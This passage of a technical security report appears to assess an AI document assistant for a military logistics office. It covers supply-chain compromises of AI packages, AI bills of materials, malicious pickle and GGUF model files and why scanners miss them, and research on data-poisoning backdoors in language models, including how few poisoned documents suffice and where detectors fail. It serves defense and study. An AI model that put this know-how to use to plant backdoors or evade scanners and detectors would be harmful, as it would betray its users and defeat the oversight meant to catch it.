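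Reachability analysis would not have helped either. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. A team could therefore have lost its credentials even after correctly showing that the assistant never called the library.

Checking where a release came from would probably have failed too. In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release system and uploaded directly to PyPI, so LiteLLM adopted a publishing method that ties uploads to the official system. In October the attacker took over that system. Comparing the package with the public source code would have worked, since Singh found three added files that were not in the source. But he also found small, harmless edits that appear in legitimate releases, so a strict comparison would flag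 those releases too.

The easiest defense would have been a "cooldown", which PyPI recommends. Developers refuse any package published in, say, the last three days, with exceptions for urgent security patches. PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each package. It estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations in March defaulted to the newest version. A cooldown would have kept both malicious releases out of the assistant, and so would a lock file, unless a developer had updated it while those releases were available.

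The damage would have occurred on the contractor's unclassified network. The malware could not have sent anything out of a properly isolated Secret network, but it would have collected the contractor's build credentials before the assistant reached that network. The problem also affects large companies. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package and published two malicious versions in roughly half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

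Scanners are dependencies too. LiteLLM traced the March attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that it ran in its own build system.

### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) extends the inventory to models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of its minimum contents in May. For a model, these include its name, version, producer, hash, license, training methods and known limitations, and any earlier model it was built from. For a dataset, they include its origin, its sensitivity and how it was collected and labelled. The list is voluntary and supplements the ordinary SBOM.

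CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used SBOM formats. Both can describe AI, though they arrange the information differently:

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX (version 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component with a "model card", a short standard description, attached | A special kind of software package |
| Design | Task, learning approach, architecture | Type of model, settings used in training, field of use |
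| Training data | Datasets listed in the model card | Separate dataset records, linked to the model as "trained on" |
| Dataset details | Contents, classification, sensitive data, who is responsible | Collection process, size, known bias, confidentiality level |
| Test results | Metrics, with room for confidence intervals and subgroups | Metrics and decision thresholds |
| Risks | Technical limitations, tradeoffs, ethical and fairness concerns | Limitations, safety risk level, degree of autonomy |

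SPDX is slightly better for tracing one dataset through several models because it gives the dataset its own record, while CycloneDX keeps more of what a reader wants to know about a model in one place. For the logistics office, the choice of format matters much less than whether anyone fills in the fields, most of which are optional. The contractor can supply the model's name, version, hash and license in an afternoon, but the dataset fields may well be marked "unknown" in either format.

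An AI BOM is also harder to use than an SBOM. An assessor can look up a library's known flaws by its name and version. No comparable catalogue exists for model weights, so the assessor cannot use a model's name and hash to look up whether its training data was poisoned or its file format is dangerous.

In December 2023, the Army asked industry about requiring a detailed AI BOM for its AI program, Project Linchpin, but it did not proceed with a formal policy, according to Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024). Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* describes the alternative, in which vendors supply a "baseball card" of key facts and the Army builds up its own ability to check for bad code and poisoned data. This may be better, because a short summary combined with competent testing is more useful than a long form full of "unknown" entries,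 but it only works if the Army can do that testing.

The Army has been firmer about ordinary software. ExecutiveGov's *Army's Doug Bush Signs Memo to Require Software Bills of Materials* reports that the Army's acquisition chief told contracting staff in August 2024 to start requiring software bills of materials (SBOMs) from vendors of all covered software. The U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) also requires program offices to store the SBOMs securely and monitor them for vulnerabilities. AFCEA's *The U.S. Army Signs Software Bill of Materials* notes that the policy did not cover cloud services at the time. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), a further Army policy memo from February 2025 requires each system's software checks to be reported during authorization, even in an "Assess Only" review.

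Requirements elsewhere are less consistent. In July 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer required vendors to Golden Dome, the missile defense program, to provide a complete bill of materials, from software to raw materials. But Greenberg Traurig's *Software bill of materials guidance for government contractors* (2025) found that SBOM requirements were not yet widespread in solicitations. Current guidance from the White House budget office lets agencies decide whether to include SBOM terms in contracts, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

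### Country of origin and section 1513

The fiscal 2026 defense act's ban on certain foreign AI applies to contractors as well as the department, so the assistant's developers should not use DeepSeek to write the user interface either. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the ban, in Section 1532, also covers Iran and North Korea and names High Flyer, a company related to DeepSeek. Waivers are possible for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism, none of which fits a logistics office well.

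A model's Chinese origin is easy to identify when a Chinese company publishes it under the company's own name. It is harder to identify when an American company has trained Chinese weights further and renamed the result. If the vendor is honest, the AI BOM should list the original model in its entry on ancestry. An assessor with doubts can compare the weights with those of published Chinese models, because further training often leaves them numerically close. This method fails if the company trained a new model on a Chinese model's answers, because the two sets of weights may not be similar. Before the contractor builds anything, the office should ask the department's lawyers whether the ban covers such descendants.

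The ban covers AI but not the many ordinary software packages used with it. Open-source contributors live in many countries and many use pseudonyms, so an assessor often cannot establish where a library comes from. In such cases, CISA's approach is to record the producer as unknown. This is accurate, but the official must still decide how much the unknown origin matters.

Section 1513 of the same act is broader and slower to take effect. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, including its source code, weights, training data and evaluation software. The framework must address supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data. The department must then change its procurement rules to require contractors who develop, deploy, store or host such AI to follow the framework.

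Ferraro (2026) points out in *CMMC For AI* that the AI security framework has no deadline. The framework is supposed to extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which assesses how well defense contractors protect certain sensitive information. That program began with the fiscal 2020 defense act and was not final until autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would arrive in late 2031. Congress did require a progress report by June 16, 2026, a date that had passed when the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* discussed the subject. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against any slowdown in AI development, which gives contractors an argument against strict rules.

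The logistics office could get some of the same protection now if its contract required a new SBOM with every release and an AI BOM that names the base model and the models it was derived from.

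## Scanning model files for malicious code

An AI bill of materials can name the assistant's base model, but naming the model doesn't make its file safe to open. Opening a model file in some formats runs a short program that the file's maker put inside it. An attacker's program would run with all the permissions of the software that loaded the model, before anyone had used the model.

Someone who loads a malicious model file may notice nothing. In *ModelScan*, McRee (2025) added a command to a sentiment classification model. When he loaded the altered file, the command read out his own cloud credentials, and the model then made its prediction as usual.

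### How loading a file can run code

Malicious model files usually use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a small interpreter carries them out in order when a program loads the file. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most do something harmless, such as adding a number to a list, but a few import or call functions.

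PyTorch, a very popular library for building models, has long used pickle for its files. For one block of weights, the instructions amount to this:

1. Import PyTorch's function for rebuilding a block of weights.
2. Collect the function's arguments, such as the dimensions of the block and the location of its numbers.
3. Call the function with those arguments.
4. Put the result in its place in the model.

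A malicious file can use the same instructions, except that step 1 imports a function for running operating system commands and step 2 supplies the command. The interpreter carries out both versions the same way. Step 1 alone can do harm, because Python runs a module's code when it imports the module.

Security researchers have warned since 2011 that loading a model stored in Python's pickle format can run malicious code. PyTorch now defaults to a "weights-only" mode, which permits only a short list of functions. This is a big improvement, but it breaks some legitimate models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found that 15.4 percent contained a file that the mode would not load. Some library maintainers switch the mode off to keep their users' models working.

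The mode has also had flaws. In April 2026, *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) described a memory error that got past it. An assessor should therefore check which version of PyTorch the assistant uses and whether any library has turned the restriction off.

### What each format can carry

| Format | What it can hold besides weights | What has gone wrong |
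|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object, with instructions to import and call functions | Attackers have uploaded malicious files to public sites |
| Safetensors | One block of text describing the model | Some libraries ran the descriptive text as code |
| ONNX | The model's design, and references to data in other files | A reference could lead to files outside the model's folder |
| GGUF | Design settings, vocabulary and a chat template | Altered templates can change answers, and a reader program had memory errors |

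Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safe replacement for pickle, and independent auditors have examined it. It is the best choice for the document assistant. But a safetensors file does not contain the model's design, so the loading software usually gets that from a settings file, and sometimes from Python code, in the same repository. Hugging Face's loading library runs such code only if the developer sets an option to trust it. An assessor can find that option with a text search of the assistant's source code.

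Attackers can also use a model's settings file to run malicious code. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple passed a model's settings to a tool that creates objects by name. The tool would call any function the settings named, including one that runs arbitrary code. Two of the three libraries work only with safetensors, so using that safe format did not protect their users. All three now check names against a list of permitted ones, and Unit 42 had found no attacks as of December 2025.

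ONNX is an open standard for moving models between machine-learning tools. A large ONNX model can keep its weights in separate files and refer to them by location. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) explains that the ONNX library did not properly confine those references to the model's folder, so loading a malicious model could read other files on the machine. This would be serious on a server that holds Secret reports. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) rates the severity of a closely related flaw at 8.7 out of 10 and lists version 1.21.0 as the fix.

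GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, packs everything into a single file. This includes the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation for the model and runs at every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the template and left the weights unchanged. When the input contained a trigger phrase, average factual accuracy fell from 90 percent to 15 percent. Without the phrase, they measured no loss. Hugging Face's automated scans passed the altered files.

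The scans passed templates that slip an extra instruction into the model's input because the scans look for code that attacks the computer, and these templates do nothing unusual to it. Comparing each template with the original developer's version works better. This is quite practical, since Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files they counted on Hugging Face in April 2026. They also note that volunteers, not the models' developers, make most GGUF files, so if the assistant needs a compressed model, the contractor should compress the developer's own weights.

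Even a model file that contains no code can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* describes such a bug in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models. An earlier fix for a similar bug had missed some places in the code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) rates the severity at 7.8. An ordinary scan of software packages should catch this kind of bug once it is public.

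### How common pickle still is

Estimates of how common pickle files are depend on which repositories are counted. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 percent. Both surveys defined "popular" as at least about 1,000 downloads a month, but only the earlier one included old repositories. New projects seem to be moving away from pickle, but the old files are still available and people still download them.

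The risk from pickle files looks greater when measured by files rather than repositories, because one repository can hold many saved versions of a model. The 929 pickle repositories that Qin and colleagues found held 9,544 pickle files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded over 1.3 million pickle files in two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files.

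*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an increase in monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, but most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version.

Leading developers of language models now mostly publish them in safetensors or GGUF format. Kellas and colleagues found that further training often reintroduces pickle, because a common training library saves its settings in a small pickle file beside the weights. The assistant doesn't need this file to run, so the contractor can delete it.

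### How static scanners work

A static scanner inspects a file without loading it. It first unpacks the file, since a PyTorch model is normally a ZIP archive with a pickle inside. It then lists the pickle's instructions, picks out the functions they import, and compares those functions with a list.

A scanner that uses a denylist flags only the forbidden functions on the list, so it produces few false alarms but misses any dangerous function that was left off. A scanner that uses an allowlist flags every function except those permitted. It misses much less, but it also flags harmless models that use an unfamiliar library.

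Some functions can't be classified as safe or dangerous by name alone. Python's "getattr", for example, fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach something dangerous, but a popular family of image-recognition models also uses it when loading. A scanner that checks only names must either miss the attacks or flag the legitimate models.

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, examines whether static scanning is dependable enough to decide which outside models may enter an organization's trusted library. Nice built a set of clean and poisoned files covering three common ways of saving a model, and ran four tools on it: Python's own pickletools, which lists a file's instructions, and the scanners Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan. Scanning could detect the injected code, but some tools flagged too many clean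 models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice therefore considers a pass/fail rule based on any single tool brittle.

Qin and colleagues put numbers on the problem. They tested three of the same tools, and their own scanner DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
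| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Examines how functions are used | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner finished. This makes PickleScan look better than it is, because seven of the malicious files used packaging that none of the three older scanners could process. If an office treats files with no result as safe, PickleScan's real miss rate is at least 7 in 92, or nearly 8 percent. The gate should reject any file that the scanner cannot finish.

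Fickling's 99.5 percent is so high because its default allowlist contains little beyond basic Python types, so almost any real model fails. Users are supposed to extend the list. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) presents this as a one-time adjustment for a file that the user is sure is safe. For a military system, each addition should come with a name and a reason, because a developer in a hurry could otherwise add entries without checking them.

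### Why scanners miss things, and why their results differ

In an earlier test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan failed to flag 9 of 84 malicious files. Five used functions missing from its denylist, three fetched more content while loading, and one made the scanner stop reading too early. PyTorch's weights-only mode, which uses an allowlist, blocked all 84 but also blocked 95 of 252 harmless models.

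Scanners can also miss malicious code because they unpack files differently from machine-learning libraries. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues) identified 22 routes by which common libraries load pickle data and found that existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. Scanners have bugs too. JFrog, a software security company, found three critical flaws in PickleScan that would let a malicious file through.

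Published error rates for the same scanner can differ widely. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 6.3 percent of their harmless files, while Ohayon and colleagues ran it on nearly the same collection and reported that it flagged every one. Ohayon's group counted any issue in the scanner's output, however minor, as a verdict of "malicious", which probably explains most of the difference. A ModelScan pass is therefore weak evidence unless the contractor also records the scanner's version and the rule for what counts as a failure.

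An ordinary antivirus scan is no substitute. In tests by Ohayon and colleagues, the open-source antivirus program ClamAV caught 3 of 79 malicious files (3.8 percent).

False alarms matter more because malicious models are rare. If a military model library receives 1,000 harmless pickle files and one malicious one, PickleScan would flag about 287 of the harmless files at the rate in the table. After the first hundred or so, a tired assessor may start approving them without looking. A similar risk exists on Hugging Face, where roughly a third of the scanned pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey carried a "caution" label. Another 21 carried an "unsafe" label, and the researchers found all 21 harmless when they inspected them by hand.

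Newer scanners try to improve detection by examining more than names. Ohayon and colleagues trained a classifier on how often each kind of instruction appears in a file. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of harmless files from their own collection, but about 39 percent of those from someone else's. This suggests that it had partly learned patterns specific to their collection.

DITTO traces what a file does with each suspicious function and uses a language model to check whether this looks like ordinary rebuilding. The results are the best so far, although the researchers built the test set themselves and included two attacks they had devised. Accuracy also depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations of an attack, but with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. The default is a DeepSeek model, which the logistics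 office could not use without a waiver, so the office would have to choose another model and repeat the tests.

### Rebuilding files instead of judging them

Content disarm and reconstruction treats every file as suspect. It extracts the parts that a policy permits and writes them to a new file, without trying to determine whether the original is malicious. Organizations already do this to PDFs and Word documents that arrive by email.

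*Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025) applies the idea to pickle. The user first chooses a policy that limits which functions a file may call and with which arguments. A modified loader then works through the instructions, making the permitted calls and skipping the others. It can save the result as safetensors, and Fickling scans the new file as a final check. The full design also includes a step for removing data hidden in the weights, but the experiments did not cover it.

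The test set contained 129 harmless models, 61 malicious files that other researchers had collected from Hugging Face, and two demonstration attacks. The loader blocked every attack and loaded every harmless model.

The 100 percent block rate is less impressive than it sounds. Two older restricted loaders also blocked every attack by refusing to load the files. Blocking depends on the policy, so a dangerous function that somebody had permitted by mistake would still run. The sample of 63 attacks is also small and not random. Even if it were random, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5 percent.

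The new loader recovered something loadable from 9 of 26 malicious pickle files and 10 of 35 malicious PyTorch files, where the older loaders recovered nothing. But an office has little reason to want these models, because someone who put a credential stealer in the file could also have tampered with the weights. Disarming the file would not fix that. The method is more useful as a routine precaution for files that are probably harmless, where it worked every time.

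### What a hash or a signature proves

The hash check that the office uses for SI-7 fails if someone can replace both the model file and the recorded hash. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An attacker who changes the file cannot produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key.

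A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since somebody with the private key signed it, but not that the file is safe or that the signer inspected its contents. If an attacker takes over the signing system, as happened to LiteLLM's release system, the malicious version can have a valid signature.

A model usually comes as dozens of files, and the signature should cover all of them. Developers normally do this by signing a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. If the manifest lists only the weights, someone can still alter the chat template without invalidating the signature.

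In the talk *The AI Odyssey*, Red Hat engineer Sharma recommends signing models with Sigstore, an open-source system that can tie a signature to the signer's login instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore suits public software, but a Secret network cannot reach its public services, so the office would need either to bring in the verification data with the model or to use military-issued keys.

The loading software must also reject files that fail the check. Halo Security describes a flaw in ONNX's function for downloading models that let an attacker bypass its check that the model came from a trusted source.

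### The sequence for the document assistant

Suppose that the assistant's base model arrives as 30 pickle files, along with some settings files and a chat template. The contractor could handle them like this:

1. Quarantine the download on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords. Record the source and date, and compare the files with any hashes that the developer has published.
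2. Convert the weights to safetensors. This step has to load the pickle files, so it should happen in a disposable container with PyTorch's weights-only mode switched on. If the mode refuses a file, someone should find out why before trying anything else. Afterwards, a short script confirms that every weight has the same value in the old and new files. The conversion will copy a backdoor in the weights as faithfully as everything else.
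3. Scan the complete new set. It should contain no pickle files and no Python code that nobody has reviewed. The settings should name only expected functions, and the template should match the developer's. The contractor should also scan the original pickle files with two different tools, and reject the whole download if either finds a real attack, even though the conversion would have removed it.
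4. Hash every file that the assistant will use and list the results in a manifest.
5. Sign the manifest. The signer should be someone other than the developer who did the conversion, and should read the scan reports first.
6. Store the files in a library that developers can read but not change. The inference server checks the signature and the hashes each time it starts, including after the transfer to the Secret network.

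The assessor's tampering test should cover the chat template as well as the weights. McRee recommends scanning a model again before deployment. If the hashes still match, a second scan with the same rules will find nothing new. But scanner developers keep adding rules, so the latest version is worth running on the stored files, and on the quarantined originals if the contractor has kept them.

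## Hidden behaviour in a model's weights

Once the contractor has converted, scanned and signed the assistant's files, they should contain no code that an attacker could run, but the weights could still be malicious. A malicious file attacks the computer that opens it, whereas a malicious model does harm through its answers, so it can be stored in a safe file and do nothing unusual to the computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats malware scanners as a defense against malicious code but not against malicious weights.

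The trigger for a backdoor can be an odd string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a whole topic. If someone had trained the assistant's model to leave shortages out of its summaries whenever a report mentioned a particular depot, the model would still pass the file scan and its hashes would match. It would probably also pass the assessor's 500 test questions, unless one of them concerned that depot and somebody compared the summary with the report.

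### How a backdoor gets into the weights

In training, a program shows the model a piece of text and adjusts the weights to make it slightly better at predicting each next word. An attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with the bad behaviour. The ordinary examples still push the model toward normal answers when the trigger is absent, so the finished weights produce both behaviours, depending on whether the trigger is present.

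An attacker would have several chances to plant hidden behaviour in the assistant's weights. The developer trained the base model on text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. An attacker could also download the finished weights, train them further and upload the result under a similar name. The contractor's own training on logistics reports is another chance, especially for an insider. Anyone who has the weights can also edit them directly, without any training data.

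An attacker may need to poison only a few hundred pages of web text to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

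Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training of an existing model so that it would comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

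The main experiment tested a very simple backdoor, though. When the trigger appeared, the models produced gibberish, which any user would notice. A backdoor that left out shortages at one depot would be subtler and might take more documents. The largest model tested was also less than a fifth the size of the assistant's. Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

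Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor can survive further training on clean data. They poisoned only the web text used for pretraining, then gave the models this further training and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, the 4-billion-weight model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of test requests. The rate was 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion. Poisoned and clean models did about equally well on general tests, averaging 58.5 and 58.3 percent at the largest size.

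Reaching 92.7 percent took about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than Souly's experiment used. The attack still sometimes worked with roughly 500,000 tokens. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5 percent. The file path is the more worrying result for a Secret network, because an attacker who cannot send anything to the network could choose a trigger that its users will type themselves.

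### What TrojAI found

The largest effort to detect backdoors was Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion works backward from a suspected bad output to an input that causes it.

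The testers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. In the language-model round of April 2024, the top four detectors all scored 1.0.

One of them, BAIT, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the model assigns unusually high probability to the rest of that sentence once it has begun. BAIT tries every token as the first word and checks whether the model then completes one particular sentence with high probability, whatever the question. In its developers' tests on 125 models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

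These scores are excellent, but the backdoors were fairly easy to detect. The models had about 7 billion weights, and their triggers worked at least 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers barely lowered the scores. But an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works half the time, particularly if hundreds of people use the model every day.

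Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on and to do worse on others. Some false alarms came from "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a clean model learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues, who also report the perfect scores, call large language models an unsolved security problem.

### Newer detectors for language models

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, and testing a million a second would take about a billion years. Testers therefore need a method that narrows down the candidates.

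Microsoft's scanner gets its shortlist from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, trigger and all.
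2. It picks out strings of characters that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures what changes. With a real trigger, the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ sharply from the normal ones.
4. It ranks the candidates by these measurements.

The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

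Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors. The largest has 70 billion weights, the same size as the assistant's model. Their simplest detection method adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to a set of prompts and counts how often the bad behaviour appears, so the tester has to know which behaviour to look for.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a way to look for backdoors without access to the model's weights. Testers feed the model's answers back to it as new prompts and check whether it happens to generate the trigger for its own backdoor.

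Another method compares a model's weights before and after further training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this comparison revealed every backdoor tested, but also flagged two clean models because they had learned at a different rate. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

The table gives the main results. Those for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

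| Method | Models | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed bad response (87.8%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Trying candidate tokens | 1 billion to 70 billion weights | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | No single rate; in one model, 97% of random tokens also "worked" |
| Feeding answers back | Six open-weight models | Trigger appeared in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds with clean models |
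| Comparing weights before and after training | Small models | All | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after the correction |

Microsoft's result is the most useful because the scanner does not need to be given the trigger or the bad behavior. However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a scanner that flagged a fifth of clean models would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

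The scanner also works best when the trigger is a fixed string and the response is a fixed sentence. Microsoft acknowledges that varied responses are harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. A topic triggers the depot backdoor, and the model then writes a different summary each time, so the scanner would probably do badly on it.

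Look-up would work less well in practice than 14 out of 28, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, and an assessor would have to think of it first. When Hughes and colleagues used optimization to search for triggers from scratch, they never recovered one. The search kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that make even a clean model drop its safety rules. They did find a clue that takes little effort to check. Planting a backdoor moved scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 points, while other scores hardly changed. But an assessor can see this shift only by comparing the model with a clean version of it.

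Comparing weights has a similar limit. The contractor has the model from before and after the contractor's training, so a comparison could help the office check that training, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

### Watching the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A backdoor has to affect some of these numbers, so researchers have looked for traces of backdoors in them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. A tool that breaks activations into simpler features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger.

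Knowing the bad behaviour helps less than knowing the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad action to a trigger with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A simple classifier trained on a model's activations can detect when a deliberately backdoored model is about to misbehave, even without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites AUC scores above 0.99 for such classifiers. They work only while the trigger is in the input, so they are better suited to monitoring a running system than to testing one before connection. If the trigger is a mention of a particular depot, for example, and none of the assessor's questions mentions it, the classifier will have nothing to detect.

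### The argument that no test can rule out a backdoor

These results show that current detectors miss things. Some people make a stronger claim, that no test before connection could ever rule out a backdoor. The argument has four premises:

1. The office did not train the base model, so someone else had an opportunity to plant a backdoor.
2. Assessors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and an attacker can pick a trigger they will not try.
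3. Inspecting the weights will not reliably reveal a backdoor that the questions missed.
4. Assessors have no other evidence before connection that could settle the matter.

If all four are true, a clean model and a backdoored one can both pass every test, so the office cannot tell from a pass which one it has.

The first premise is true of any downloaded model. It holds even if the developer is honest, because the developer cannot read all the web text used in training.

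The second is backed by a mathematical proof. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a hidden check that makes the model approve any application whose tiny details, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid digital signature made with the firm's secret key. A tester who could find an application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree could also forge signatures, which cryptographers believe no computer program can do in a feasible amount of time.

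This method works for any classifier, but it assumes that the tester can only query the model. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

For the third premise, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and all the training data. A dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. It covers two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Large language models have dozens of layers and learn differently, so the third premise remains unproven for them. The paper's summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad when the tester has the weights.

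Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the argument further. If an attacker plants the trigger rule only through labeled training examples, the training process has to learn the rule from them. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too, so it cannot be easy for a model to learn but impossible for a defender to reconstruct. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

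Kaneko's result would help an office that had already caught its assistant misbehaving several times and could learn from those examples, but an assessor working before connection has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, and it concerns how to reconstruct a trigger, not how to detect that one exists.

The strict conclusion is unproven for a model like the assistant's, but nobody has a test that refutes it. Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor, even though they gave their methods considerable help. An assessor should act as if the third premise were true.

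The fourth premise is weaker, since the office can gather evidence about where the model came from. Ruling something out is also a very high standard. Officials authorize ordinary software even though testing cannot prove that it is free of hidden code. But a reviewer can read its source code, so more doubt remains about a model.

### Living with the doubt

Documented provenance reduces the number of people who could have planted a backdoor. If the contractor downloads the weights from the developer's account and compares the hashes, it can rule out a copy altered by a stranger. If it keeps every report used for further training, a second person can read a few hundred of them in a week or two. Neither step addresses poisoned web pages in the developer's data, so the office depends on the developer's filtering, which it usually cannot check.

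Restricting what the model can reach limits the damage from an undetected backdoor. The attack by Hu and colleagues needs an agent that can run commands and fetch a program from the internet. An assistant that only writes text, on a server with no internet access, can do neither. It could still leave a supply shortage out of what it writes, so the restriction protects the network much better than it protects logistics.

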